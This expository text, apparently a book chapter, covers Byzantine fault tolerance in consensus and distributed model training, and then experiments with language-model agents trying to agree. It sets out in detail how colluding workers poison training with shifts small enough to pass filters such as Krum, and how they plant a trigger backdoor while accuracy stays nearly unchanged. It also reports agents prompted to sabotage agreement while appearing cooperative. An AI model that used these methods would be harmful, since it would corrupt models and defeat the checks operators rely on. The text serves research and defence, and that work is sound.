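A stricter form of validity requires the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Every point in that hull allocates exactly the whole budget, so (0, 0, 0) is excluded. Pirani and colleagues describe a method that meets this requirement, in which each agent computes a safe point every round and moves towards it. A safe point is guaranteed to lie in that hull whichever f of the points are false.

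Such a point is certain to exist only if the agent has at least (f + 1)(d + 1) points, where d is the number of quantities. With f = 1, a position on a map requires six points, and a model with a million parameters requires 2,000,002. Groups that train a model together therefore need another way to filter out false values.

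## Small deviations that pass the filter

Trimming discards extreme reports, so an agent that wants to influence a group may do better with moderate ones. Most research on this problem concerns distributed machine learning, in which many computers, called workers, train one model together. In each round, every worker proposes changes to the model's parameters, and a rule combines the proposals. Byzantine workers can send proposals that look normal but slightly bias the result in each of thousands of rounds.

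### Steering a single number

In the previous section's network of five fully connected agents, the four honest agents again start at 10, 12, 14 and 20 and use W-MSR with f = 1 and equal weights. This time, the deviant always reports the highest value any honest agent currently holds. If it knows the starting values, it can calculate all the later ones, because W-MSR is deterministic.

| After round | Lowest honest value | Middle two | Highest honest value |
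|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 and 14 | 20 |
| 1 | 14 | 15.33 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 15.29 | 15.72 | 15.92 |
| 3 | 15.66 | 15.79 | 15.82 |
| 4 | 15.76 | 15.80 | 15.80 |

In the first round, the agents at 10, 12 and 14 each receive 20 twice, discard one copy and keep the other. The agent at 20 keeps the deviant's report because the report is no higher than the agent's own value, so the agent averages 12, 14, 20 and 20 and moves to 16.5.

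The group settles at 15.8, although the honest starting values average 14. A deviant that reported 100 in every round brought the group to only 15.3, so the moderate lie shifts the result more than the extreme one. Every guarantee still holds, since the honest agents agree and none of them ever leaves the honest range.

The deviant's influence fades because the honest agents' values converge. After four rounds, those values are within 0.04 of each other, and a report inside that range can hardly move them. But if new data keep pushing the honest values apart, the deviant always retains some influence over them.

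### When honest agents keep learning

In distributed optimisation, each agent has a loss function, which uses that agent's own data to assign a loss to every possible value x. The group looks for the x with the lowest average loss. In the usual method, each agent averages its value with its neighbours' and then takes a small step in the direction that lowers its own loss. The steps shrink over time so that the group can settle.

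This method is as fragile as plain averaging. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) proved in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* that a deviant agent that never changes its value draws all the honest agents to that value, whatever their data, if its messages can reach all of them, directly or through other agents.

A deviant can also steer the group without looking stubborn. Suppose the honest agents' costs are (x − 10)², (x − 12)², (x − 14)² and (x − 20)², so their joint optimum is 14. A deviant that wants the group to choose 50 can follow the algorithm exactly but act as if its cost were (x − 194)², because 10, 12, 14, 20 and 194 average 50. The other agents cannot object, since an honest agent could have had that cost function. Sundaram and Gharesifard conclude that if an algorithm always finds the exact optimum when everyone is honest, a single deviant can make it produce any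 result and remain undetected. Their theorem applies when agents can have any convex (bowl-shaped) cost function with a bounded slope. A designer who knows more about the honest costs can rule out some false cost functions.

Their remedy is to trim as in W-MSR before each step. On networks that are robust enough for W-MSR, the honest agents then agree on a value between the lowest and the highest of their individual optima, but that value may never settle on one point. In their example, three honest agents have their optimum at 0, a fourth has its optimum at 9, and a fifth agent is deviant. The honest optimum is 2.25. While the deviant copies the three agents at the low end, they discard the fourth agent's value as too extreme, and the whole group drifts towards 0. The deviant then reports a value above the fourth agent's, so the others discard the deviant's report and use the fourth agent's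 value. The group drifts back up, towards about 2.45 if the weights are equal, and the deviant can repeat the cycle forever.

Guaranteeing a result within the range of the honest agents' optima can also make the result worse when no agent deviates. Suppose ten fully connected agents use a rule that gives this guarantee with up to three Byzantine agents. Seven honest agents have their optimum at 0, and the other three act as if theirs is at 10. If those three are Byzantine, the honest range is the single point 0, so the rule must choose 0. If they are honest, the rule receives the same messages and must again choose 0, although the optimum for all ten is now 3, so the three agents with unusual data have no influence on the result.

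The loss can be much larger on a sparse network under the f-local assumption. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe a 3-robust network in which a quarter of the agents are placed so that every other agent has at most one of them as a neighbour. With f = 1, the whole quarter could be Byzantine. A rule with the same guarantee must therefore ignore 25 of 100 agents.

Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, showed that fully connected groups face a similar limit, in this case on how many honest agents can count towards the result. No algorithm can minimise the honest agents' average cost in every case once f is above 0. The best substitute is a weighted average of their costs in which some weights may be zero. If f of the agents are in fact Byzantine, an algorithm can guarantee a positive weight to at most n − 2f honest agents. In a group of ten with three Byzantine agents,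 the guarantee covers at most four of the seven honest ones. One of their algorithms reaches this limit by trimming the slopes of the agents' cost functions instead of values. At each candidate x, it discards up to f of the steepest upward slopes and up to f of the steepest downward ones, and it chooses an x where the remaining slopes cancel out.

### Redundancy makes the exact optimum attainable

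These limits apply when the honest agents' cost functions may differ in any way, but the group can do better if the agents have overlapping information. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, showed that a trusted server collecting reports from n agents, of which up to f < n/2 are Byzantine, can find the honest optimum if and only if the agents have 2f-redundancy. This means that any n − 2f honest agents have the same joint optimum as all the honest agents. With ten agents and f = 3, for example, any four honest agents must be enough to determine the honest optimum.

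To see why this suffices, suppose each agent reports its whole cost function and each group has a single optimum. The server looks for n − f reports such that every n − 2f of them have the same optimum. The honest agents provide at least one such set. At most f members of any such set are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f are honest, which is enough to determine the correct answer. Byzantine agents can stay in the set only if their reports agree with that answer.

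The four agents with optima at 10, 12, 14 and 20 have no such redundancy, because removing the agent at 20 lowers the optimum from 14 to 12. For such cases, Gupta and Vaidya offer a weaker guarantee that requires only non-negative costs and a Byzantine minority. In the group of ten with three Byzantine agents, the server can find a point at which some group of four honest agents has a total cost no higher than the lowest possible total for all seven. The guarantee does not cover the other three honest agents, whose costs may be high.

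Training a model on shared data comes closer to meeting the condition. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that redundancy holds trivially when all agents draw their data from the same distribution. But real samples are finite and noisy, so two agents with equally good data still find slightly different optima. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) therefore accepts a result that misses the exact optimum by a small error ε. The matching condition, (2f, ε)-redundancy, requires that the optimum of any n − f agents move by at most ε when up to f of them drop out. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), this condition is necessary and sufficient for a deterministic algorithm to come close to the true optimum, with closeness also measured by ε.

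Redundancy therefore has to come from the data or the task. Honest agents with different information or aims lack it, no matter how well the network connects them.

### Agreeing on many quantities

Filtering each of a model's many parameters separately has the same problem as the budget example in the previous section. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each parameter, has this problem even when nobody lies. For the budget proposals (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0).

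Requiring the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest points prevents this, but the number of agents needed then grows with the number of quantities, d.

| Requirement | Agents needed | d = 100, f = 1 | d = 100, f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each quantity within its own honest range | 3f + 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Convex hull, exact agreement, synchronous | max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1) | 102 | 304 |
| Convex hull, approximate agreement, asynchronous | (d + 2)f + 1 | 103 | 307 |

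Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, proved both convex-hull bounds, and Mendes and Herlihy independently proved the asynchronous one. The case f = 1 shows why the synchronous bound holds. Any agent might be the Byzantine one, so the result must lie in the convex hull of the remaining points whichever agent is left out. Suppose there are only d + 1 agents. Agent 1 holds (1, 0, …, 0), agent 2 holds (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on up to agent d, and the last agent holds all zeros. Without agent 1, every remaining point has 0 as its first coordinate, so the result must too. The same holds for every other coordinate, so the result must be the all-zero point. But without the last agent, the coordinates of every point in the hull add up to 1. No point meets all these conditions, so the group needs at least one more agent.

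With (d + 1)f + 1 agents, a suitable point always exists. Tverberg proved that one can divide that many points into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls all share a point. Removing any f agents leaves at least one group complete, so the shared point still lies in the convex hull of the remaining agents. The method that Pirani and colleagues describe requires (f + 1)(d + 1) points, which is more than a safe point needs. For a position on a map (d = 2) and f = 1, it requires six points, although four are enough.

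The bound rises by f in an asynchronous network. Simple iterative rules of the W-MSR type need (d + 2)f + 1 agents in synchronous networks and (d + 4)f + 1 in asynchronous ones. For a single quantity (d = 1), these equal the 3f + 1 and 5f + 1 given in the previous section.

Finding a safe point can also take a lot of computation. Vaidya and Garg's method considers every way to leave out f agents. For d = 100 and f = 1 there are 102 ways, but for f = 10 the group needs 1,011 agents and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways. In *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) reduce the work by having each agent sort its neighbours' points along one dimension at a time. The agent finds one safe point among the lowest (d + 1)f + 1 points and another among the highest, then averages the two with its own point. The computation no longer depends on the number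 of neighbours, but it still grows with d and f.

In *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus*, Xiang and Vaidya (2016) studied whether weaker forms of validity would require fewer agents. Under one form, the result must lie in the convex hull for every selection of k of the d quantities, rather than for all d together. With k = 1, each quantity is treated separately and 3f + 1 agents suffice, but with k = 2 the group already needs as many agents as under the full requirement.

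Another form lets the result lie outside the convex hull by a fixed distance. This does not reduce the number of agents needed either, because the bound must also hold when honest points are so far apart that the fixed distance hardly matters. The number falls only if the allowed distance grows with the distances between honest points. For f = 1, d + 1 agents can then agree on a point whose distance from the hull is at most 1/(d − 1) of the largest distance between two honest points. For d = 100, this reduces the number of agents needed from 102 to 101.

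Models have far more than 100 parameters, so designers of distributed learning systems dropped the convex hull requirement and looked for rules that work with a few dozen workers.

### Filters for training a model

Usually, one trusted server sends the current parameters to all the workers in each round. Each worker trains on its own share of the data and returns its new parameters, and the server combines them. The server receives every report directly, so equivocation is no longer a problem, and a combining rule can in principle tolerate any minority of Byzantine workers.

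*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes the leading rules of the time. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. A variant averages the n − 2f values closest to the median. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, accepts one worker's entire update. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, then selects the update with the smallest total.

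Suppose five workers report 10, 12, 14, 20 and 100 for a single parameter, and f = 1. The median is 14, and the trimmed mean is 15.3. Krum sums the squared distances from each value to its two nearest neighbours and selects 12, which has the lowest total (2² + 2² = 8). All three results are reasonable, while the plain average would be 31.2.

When a model has many parameters, Krum can miss a large change to one of them, because that change hardly affects the total distance between updates. El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed this out in 2018 and proposed Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates and then applies a variant of the trimmed mean to them. Bulyan requires at least 4f + 3 workers.

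The designers of these rules assumed that honest updates cluster around a common mean and that an attacker has to send an update far from that mean to do harm.

### A shift within the normal spread

Baruch and colleagues showed that the second assumption was wrong. Their attackers all send the same update, which differs slightly from the honest mean in every parameter. To see how large the shift can be, suppose the honest values of one parameter follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine and all report the same value above μ. If two honest workers report higher values, 26 of the 50 values are at or above the attackers' value, which makes it the median.

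In general, the attackers need s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest workers beyond their own value. Baruch and colleagues choose the largest shift zσ for which

Φ(z) < (n − s)/n,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. Here (n − s)/n is 48/50 = 0.96, so z is 1.75. This is somewhat optimistic, because it counts all 50 workers, while only the 26 honest ones can lie beyond the attackers' value by chance. On average, just one of them is more than 1.75σ above the mean. If one counts only honest workers, the ratio becomes 24/26, and the shift falls to about 1.43σ.

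When all workers draw their data from the same distribution, the attackers can estimate μ and σ without seeing the honest workers' updates, using what their own machines would have sent if they had followed the rule.

The same attack defeats Krum because small differences in many parameters add up. In a model with d parameters that vary independently, two honest updates are typically σ√(2d) apart. An update that lies zσ from the mean in every parameter is about σ√((1 + z²)d) from each honest update. If z is below 1, the false update is therefore closer to the honest ones than they are to each other. Attackers who send identical updates gain a further advantage, because the distance between those updates is zero.

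Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 workers on two image-recognition tasks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They first measured the effect of shifting every worker's parameters with no defence in place. A shift of 1σ reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10, the harder task, because honest workers' parameters vary more on it, which makes σ larger.

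They then shifted the updates from a fifth of the workers by 1σ on CIFAR-10 and compared the aggregation rules. The reported accuracy losses must be relative to the original 59.6%, since a drop of 66 percentage points for Krum would put its accuracy below zero.

| Rule | Loss of accuracy | Approximate accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
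| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift to 0.2σ, whereas the filters discarded honest updates and gave the attackers more weight. Plain averaging is still unsafe, since one worker can ruin it with an absurd report. Krum lost 33% even when only 5% of the workers were Byzantine.

For ten Byzantine workers out of 51, the formula supports a shift of only about 0.5σ, half the shift used in the tests. The filters' failure at 1σ is therefore an experimental finding about two small networks, and the calculation about the median does not fully explain it.

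### Hidden behaviour

Attackers may prefer a model that appears to work but has a backdoor, a response it gives only to inputs they have chosen. Baruch and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor, and if a parameter ended up too far from the honest mean, they moved it to within 0.2σ of that mean. This deviation is well inside the range that the formula allows for 12 attackers among 51 workers. The trigger, a bright square in the corner of an image, was meant to make the model choose one particular class.

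| Rule | Trigger works, MNIST | Trigger works, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |

On MNIST, the backdoor worked almost every time despite the filters. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect an attack. Plain averaging again resisted the backdoor better, but in another MNIST test with a larger shift, the trigger worked every time against it too.

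### Using history and mixing updates

These results apply to the defences of 2019, which judged each round separately. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that attackers can defeat such defences by coordinating their shifts across rounds, even if their influence in each round is limited. They proposed that workers send a running average of their past updates, known as worker momentum, and that the server limit how far any one worker's average can move the result.

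Momentum helps because honest noise changes direction from round to round, while an attacker's push has to keep the same direction to have an effect. If each worker gives its previous running average a weight of 0.9 and its newest update 0.1, independent noise shrinks from σ to about 0.23σ. An attacker who wants to stay within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean can then shift its reports by only about 0.34σ instead of 1.5σ. Weighting the past more heavily reduces this shift further, but makes honest updates respond more slowly to changes in the model.

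Momentum averages each worker's updates over time, so it does not remove lasting differences between honest workers. A hospital with unusual patients, for example, sends unusual updates in every round. To address this, *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah et al., 2023) has the server replace each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, counting the update itself, before filtering.

For example, suppose the honest workers report 10, 12, 14 and 20, and a Byzantine worker also reports 20. With f = 1, the plain trimmed mean is 15.3. Mixing replaces 10 with the average of the four values nearest to it (10, 12, 14 and one 20), which is 14. The values 12 and 14 also become 14, and each 20 becomes 16.5. The trimmed mean of the mixed values is 14.8, closer to the honest average of 14. Mixing brings the honest updates closer together, which leaves a false update less room to deviate without being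 filtered out.

Some error remains under any rule. In the group of ten, seven agents had their optimum at 0 and three reported an optimum at 10. The honest optimum is 3 if all ten are honest and 0 if the three are lying. The reports are the same in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer and be off by at least 1.5 in one of them. More rounds of training do not help, because the reports remain the same in both cases. This minimum error grows with the share of Byzantine agents that the rule must tolerate and with the differences between honest ones. Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing brings standard filters to within a constant factor of the best achievable error.

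More recent research examines how close a group can get to the honest average, or centroid, when its members must also agree without a trusted server. A point in the convex hull can still be far from the centroid. *Improved Solutions for Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Centroid Computation* (2023) reports that earlier rules for choosing a safe point have unbounded relative error. This error is measured relative to the radius of the smallest ball that contains every centroid the honest agents might have, given the points received.

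The alternative is to stay within a box, which bounds each quantity separately. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) does this for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. If fewer than a third of the agents are Byzantine, its algorithm's result lies within 2√d radii of the honest agents' geometric median, where d is the number of parameters. For the centroid, *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) proves a bound of 2√min(n, d) radii for a box method with n agents. With 100 agents, ten of them Byzantine, and a million parameters, that is 20 radii. The paper also proves that no method that stays in the box can guarantee an error below about 2.1 radii in such a group, so a better algorithm might reduce the error but could not eliminate it.

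### Many small pushes

Byzantine workers whose influence is limited in each round can still have a large influence over a whole training run. Suppose the honest average fluctuates randomly by 0.1σ from round to round, and Byzantine workers push it by 0.1σ in the same direction every round. In any single round, the push is no larger than ordinary noise. Over 10,000 rounds, the random fluctuations largely cancel and add up to about 10σ, while the pushes add up to 1,000σ.

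The model may not move that far. If a parameter matters for the task, training on the honest workers' data pulls it back, more strongly the further it has moved. The drift stops where this pull equals the push, leaving a lasting error of limited size. If a change does not affect the model's performance on the honest data, nothing pulls the model back. Backdoors exploit this. Ordinary training images contain no bright square in the corner, so training on them does not correct the model's response to one.

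Keeping records over many rounds makes it easier to notice a worker that steadily pushes a parameter in one direction. An honest worker with typical data should be above the median for a given parameter in about half the rounds, and the chance of it being above the median twenty rounds in a row is about one in a million. But an honest worker with unusual data may be above the median every time. Excluding every persistently unusual worker would stop some attacks but also remove the honest workers whose data differ most from everyone else's.

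## Language-model agents trying to agree on a number

In the examples so far, every honest agent ran a fixed program, so only the Byzantine agents were unpredictable. A language-model agent usually receives its rule as a written instruction, or prompt, and may apply it differently from round to round. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether groups of such agents can agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, with and without Byzantine members.

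### A game with no right answer

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each honest agent a random starting number. No number was better than any other, so the agents had no reason to defend their own. In every round, each agent received everyone's number from the previous round and a shortened version of their reasons. It then proposed a number, explained it to the group, wrote private notes for the next round and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

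A game could end in three ways:

- Valid consensus: the game stopped while all honest agents held the same number, and at least one honest agent had started with it.
- Invalid consensus: the game stopped, but one of these conditions failed.
- No consensus: the 50 rounds ran out.

The researchers first ran 600 games without any Byzantine agents, using the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B (about 8 and 14 billion parameters) in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Only 41.6% of the games ended in valid consensus. The larger model reached it in 67.4% of its games and the smaller one in 15.8%. Across both models, the share fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16.

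The wording of the prompt also mattered. When it warned that Byzantine agents might be present, Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 59.1% of games. With the other prompt, it succeeded in 75.4% and needed about half as many rounds. The published text of that second prompt tells the agents that none of them are Byzantine and that they should trust each other, although Berdoz and colleagues describe it as not mentioning Byzantine agents. The comparison is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, so it does not show how much harm the warning does on its own.

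In the second experiment, eight honest Qwen3-14B agents played with one to four Byzantine agents, which were prompted to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. There were 25 games for each number of Byzantine agents. Berdoz and colleagues report that valid consensus quickly collapsed. Most failures were timeouts, in which the Byzantine agents kept the group from deciding (a failure of liveness). They seldom got the group to agree on an invalid number.

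### How far the rules of the game explain the timeouts

A Byzantine agent can always vote to continue, so the honest agents may have to supply the two-thirds majority on their own.

| Byzantine agents | All agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

With three or four Byzantine agents, one honest agent that keeps voting to continue can block the decision. A classical quorum can also require every honest vote when the Byzantine agents stay silent, but a language model, unlike an honest program, may not cast the votes its protocol requires.

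Occasional hesitation would not cause many timeouts. Suppose the eight honest agents have settled on a number, and each independently votes to stop with 80% probability in each round. All eight would vote to stop in about one round out of six, with an 84% chance of this happening within ten rounds. If groups still time out after 50 rounds, the agents either never settled on a number or had a common reason not to vote to stop.

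The prompt may have contributed to the timeouts. It tells honest agents that to win, "ALL agents must propose the SAME value", which a single Byzantine agent can make impossible. A separate prompt for the voting step says that only the honest agents have to match. An agent that follows the first instruction may keep looking for a number that everyone will accept. Berdoz and colleagues did not test a version without this contradiction, so the number of timeouts it caused is unknown.

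Honest agents may also change their answers after they have agreed. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents working on mathematical problems often revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning, so a majority in one round may disappear in the next. The group then needs a way to tell stable agreement from coincidence. Quorum protocols avoid this problem because honest programs do not vote for conflicting decisions.

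The task is easy for ordinary software. Berdoz and colleagues ruled out equivocation and let every agent message every other, so all honest agents received the same list of numbers. A program that takes the median of that list gives them all the same number after one round, and that number lies in the honest range as long as the Byzantine agents are a minority. The failures therefore come from how the prompted agents handled an easy problem, and they do not contradict the theory.

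Invalid consensus was rare, but this is weaker evidence because the study tested only one Byzantine strategy and two models from one family. Agents told to cause confusion may not be good at steering a group towards a chosen number.

### Trimming the list before the model reads it

Anand and Pappas used a simpler game in which fifteen honest agents ran Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. Each agent saw only the previous round's numbers, without reasons, and the game lasted a fixed number of rounds with no voting. To split the honest agents, the researchers prompted some Byzantine agents to propose numbers near 0 and others to propose numbers near 50.

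Anand and Pappas also defined valid consensus differently from Berdoz and colleagues, requiring only that all honest agents hold the same number at the end. If the honest agents start at 10, 12, 14 and 20 and all finish at 15, Anand and Pappas count this as valid, but Berdoz and colleagues would not, because no agent started at 15. Anand and Pappas would also accept a game in which the Byzantine agents got everyone to finish at 49, so the success rates in the two papers are not directly comparable.

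The definition of Berdoz and colleagues is too strict for any rule to guarantee once a single agent is Byzantine. If nine agents report nine different starting numbers and the Byzantine one otherwise behaves like the rest, whichever number the group chooses might be the one that no honest agent started with. The definition of Anand and Pappas is too loose, because it places no limit on the number the group settles on.

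With fifteen honest agents, the bound n ≥ 3f + 1 allows up to seven Byzantine ones, but the groups often failed to reach agreement with far fewer. Anand and Pappas then had ordinary code remove the f lowest and f highest numbers before the list reached the model, and agreement rose to about 100%. The table shows how often the groups agreed at different temperatures, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output.

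| Temperature | Filter | No Byzantine agents | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | off | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | on | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | off | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | on | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | off | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | on | – | 100% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten games, and the unfiltered results vary widely. With two Byzantine agents, the rate was 10% at a temperature of 0.5 in this test. In another test it was 40% for games of ten rounds, 70% for twenty and 20% for thirty. More rounds did not help against larger numbers of Byzantine agents, and with six, unfiltered groups never agreed at any of the three lengths. The filter's advantage is much larger than the noise in most of these comparisons.

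In practice, a designer will not know the exact number of Byzantine agents. Anand and Pappas therefore set the filter to assume six (f = 6) when the actual number was none, two or four. Every group agreed, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of groups, respectively, without the filter.

The improvement from 60% to 100% with no Byzantine agents shows that the filter does more than remove false reports. Removing six numbers from each end of a list of fifteen leaves only the middle three. Each model then reads a few similar numbers instead of a long, scattered list, and can agree with the others by repeating one of them. In this case, the models agree mostly because the code has already narrowed the numbers they can choose from.

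Anand and Pappas also tested the network they had checked against the condition of Vaidya and colleagues, in which not every pair of agents was linked. Unfiltered groups usually reached agreement with up to four Byzantine agents present, and the filter added little. Anand and Pappas suggest that the honest majority on this densely connected network already made the group robust. But unfiltered agents did badly on the fully connected network, which is at least as robust as any other network of the same size. Agents with fewer neighbours also have fewer numbers to read, which may make the task easier for a small model. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

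### Why the filter worked beyond the bound

On the fully connected network, the filter continued to work with more than seven Byzantine agents. Anand and Pappas explain that exceeding the bound only means that some adversary could defeat the group, and theirs was not a strong one. Suppose four Byzantine agents report numbers near 0 and four report numbers near 50. With f = 8, the filter removes eight numbers from each end, four Byzantine and four honest, which leaves seven honest numbers. Byzantine numbers inside the honest range, as in the previous section, could pass the filter.

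Another reason, unrelated to the adversary's skill, is that the bound of n ≥ 3f + 1 depends on equivocation, and here each Byzantine agent sent everyone the same number. If all honest agents ran code that averaged the same trimmed list, they would agree after one round despite any Byzantine minority. Agreement in this game was therefore possible even when the bound was not met.

A separate test found a much smaller benefit. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the filter to three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B and one Byzantine agent. The honest agents could also exchange short messages, and their prompts made one stubborn and another easy to influence. Without an attack, they agreed in 45.8% of games.

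| Byzantine agent's behaviour | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 30.4% | 66.1% |
| Extreme numbers | 24.4% | 36.5% |

The filtered group facing random numbers did better than the group with no Byzantine agent, which again suggests that trimming helps honest agents coordinate. The result for extreme numbers is harder to reconcile with the theory, because four agents are enough to tolerate one Byzantine member and the filter is designed to remove extreme reports. The stubborn agent and the ten-round limit may explain part of the shortfall. Ju and colleagues also found that a Byzantine agent with persuasive messages did more damage than one sending random or extreme numbers, and a numerical filter does not screen the content of messages.

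### A prompted agent is not an averaging rule

The filter controls what the model reads but not what it returns. If the surviving numbers are 12, 14 and 15, a program that averages them must return a number between 12 and 15, but a language model may return 25. The proof for W-MSR does not cover such an answer, so an agent that gives one counts towards f even if nobody has attacked it.

Even if each agent rarely errs, the number that have erred can soon exceed what the group can tolerate. Suppose each of fifteen agents independently has a 5% chance of giving an answer outside the permitted range in each round. After ten rounds, about six will have done so at least once, but a group of fifteen can tolerate only four Byzantine agents if equivocation is possible.

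Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how often eight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters depart from averaging. In each test, a model saw a conversation in which it had already given its confidence in a statement, such as 35%, and then learned another agent's confidence. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new answers lay outside the range between the two opinions. Models also change their answers when they hear from no other agent, and after correcting for that drift the range was 4% to 38%. When the two opinions were far apart, some answers moved away from the other agent's.

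Such departures can undo progress towards agreement. In groups of twelve real agents, the gap between the highest and lowest confidence widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model, but it never widened under averaging.

These tests used statements about the world, many of them true or false, so an answer outside the range was not always a mistake. If two agents are 80% and 95% confident in a false claim, a model that has learned the truth has good reason to answer 30%. Answering outside the range has no such benefit when the agents only need to agree on a number. Dhayalkar's percentages therefore don't apply to the number games, but they do show that methods for reaching agreement among language models can't assume the models will average their answers.

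Stubborn agents can control the outcome in a group that uses plain averaging, but they influence language models less. Dhayalkar simulated groups of 10,000 agents from the measured responses and fixed 10% of the agents at a confidence of 95%. This moved the group's average by at most 15 percentage points, but for one model the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%.

Part of that fall may come from defining consensus as a standard deviation below 0.12. If the calculation includes the stubborn agents, a group's standard deviation is 0.135 even when the other 90% all hold exactly 50%, so the group fails. Still, the small shift in the average fits Berdoz and colleagues' finding that deviants block agreement more easily than they control its outcome.

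Guarantees for groups without Byzantine agents also depend on language models following the assumed update rule. *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) proves that a group can reach approximate agreement before it uses up its computing budget, assuming that each agent's new position is a weighted average with fixed weights. The paper also reports that live language-model agents showed the predicted trade-offs between speed and computing use. This is evidence about those agents on that task, but the proof covers only agents whose answers follow the weights.

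A designer can get a guarantee by having code perform the update. The simplest way is to let each model choose a starting number and then run W-MSR without calling the model again. A less restrictive way is to let the model answer in every round and have code move any answer outside the surviving numbers to the nearest surviving one. This keeps the honest agents in the honest range, but they may still fail to agree. For example, two honest agents at 0 and 10 could swap numbers in every round.

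Code can prevent this as well. Suppose the network is fully connected and no agent can equivocate, so that all honest agents hold the same trimmed list. The code sets each agent's new value to the midpoint between its model's corrected answer and the average of that list. The average is the same for every honest agent, and the corrected answers all lie in the honest range, so the new gap between any two honest agents is at most half the previous range. Whatever the models output, a range of 50 shrinks to less than 1 in six rounds.

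The drawback is that the models' reasoning has less influence. This doesn't matter when any number will do. But if the number is an estimate and one agent discovers that everyone else has made an error, the code may stop that agent from giving the right answer.

### Larger groups and stronger models

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and stronger ones may follow instructions more reliably. *AgentsNet* (2025) tested how well several models reach agreement when there are no Byzantine agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Gemini 2.5 models scored 0.99 or 1.00 out of 1, while the weakest models scored 0.67 and 0.69.

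Agents can also reach agreement in much larger groups than those of Berdoz and colleagues. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two meaningless labels, split evenly across the group. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw the labels of all the others and picked its own. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not ask them to agree. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

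For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent picks label A followed one formula,

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 60% of the group hold A, then m = 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent picks A with a probability of 69%, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the probability is only 55%, and the majority tends to shrink. The change comes at β = 1.

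Unanimity requires a stronger force, about ½ ln N for a group of N agents. At that value, each member of a unanimous group still picks the other label with a probability of about 1/N, so on average one agent dissents each time the whole group has had a turn. If the force is weaker, the group reaches unanimity only through a rare run of chance without dissent, and the wait for one grows exponentially with N.

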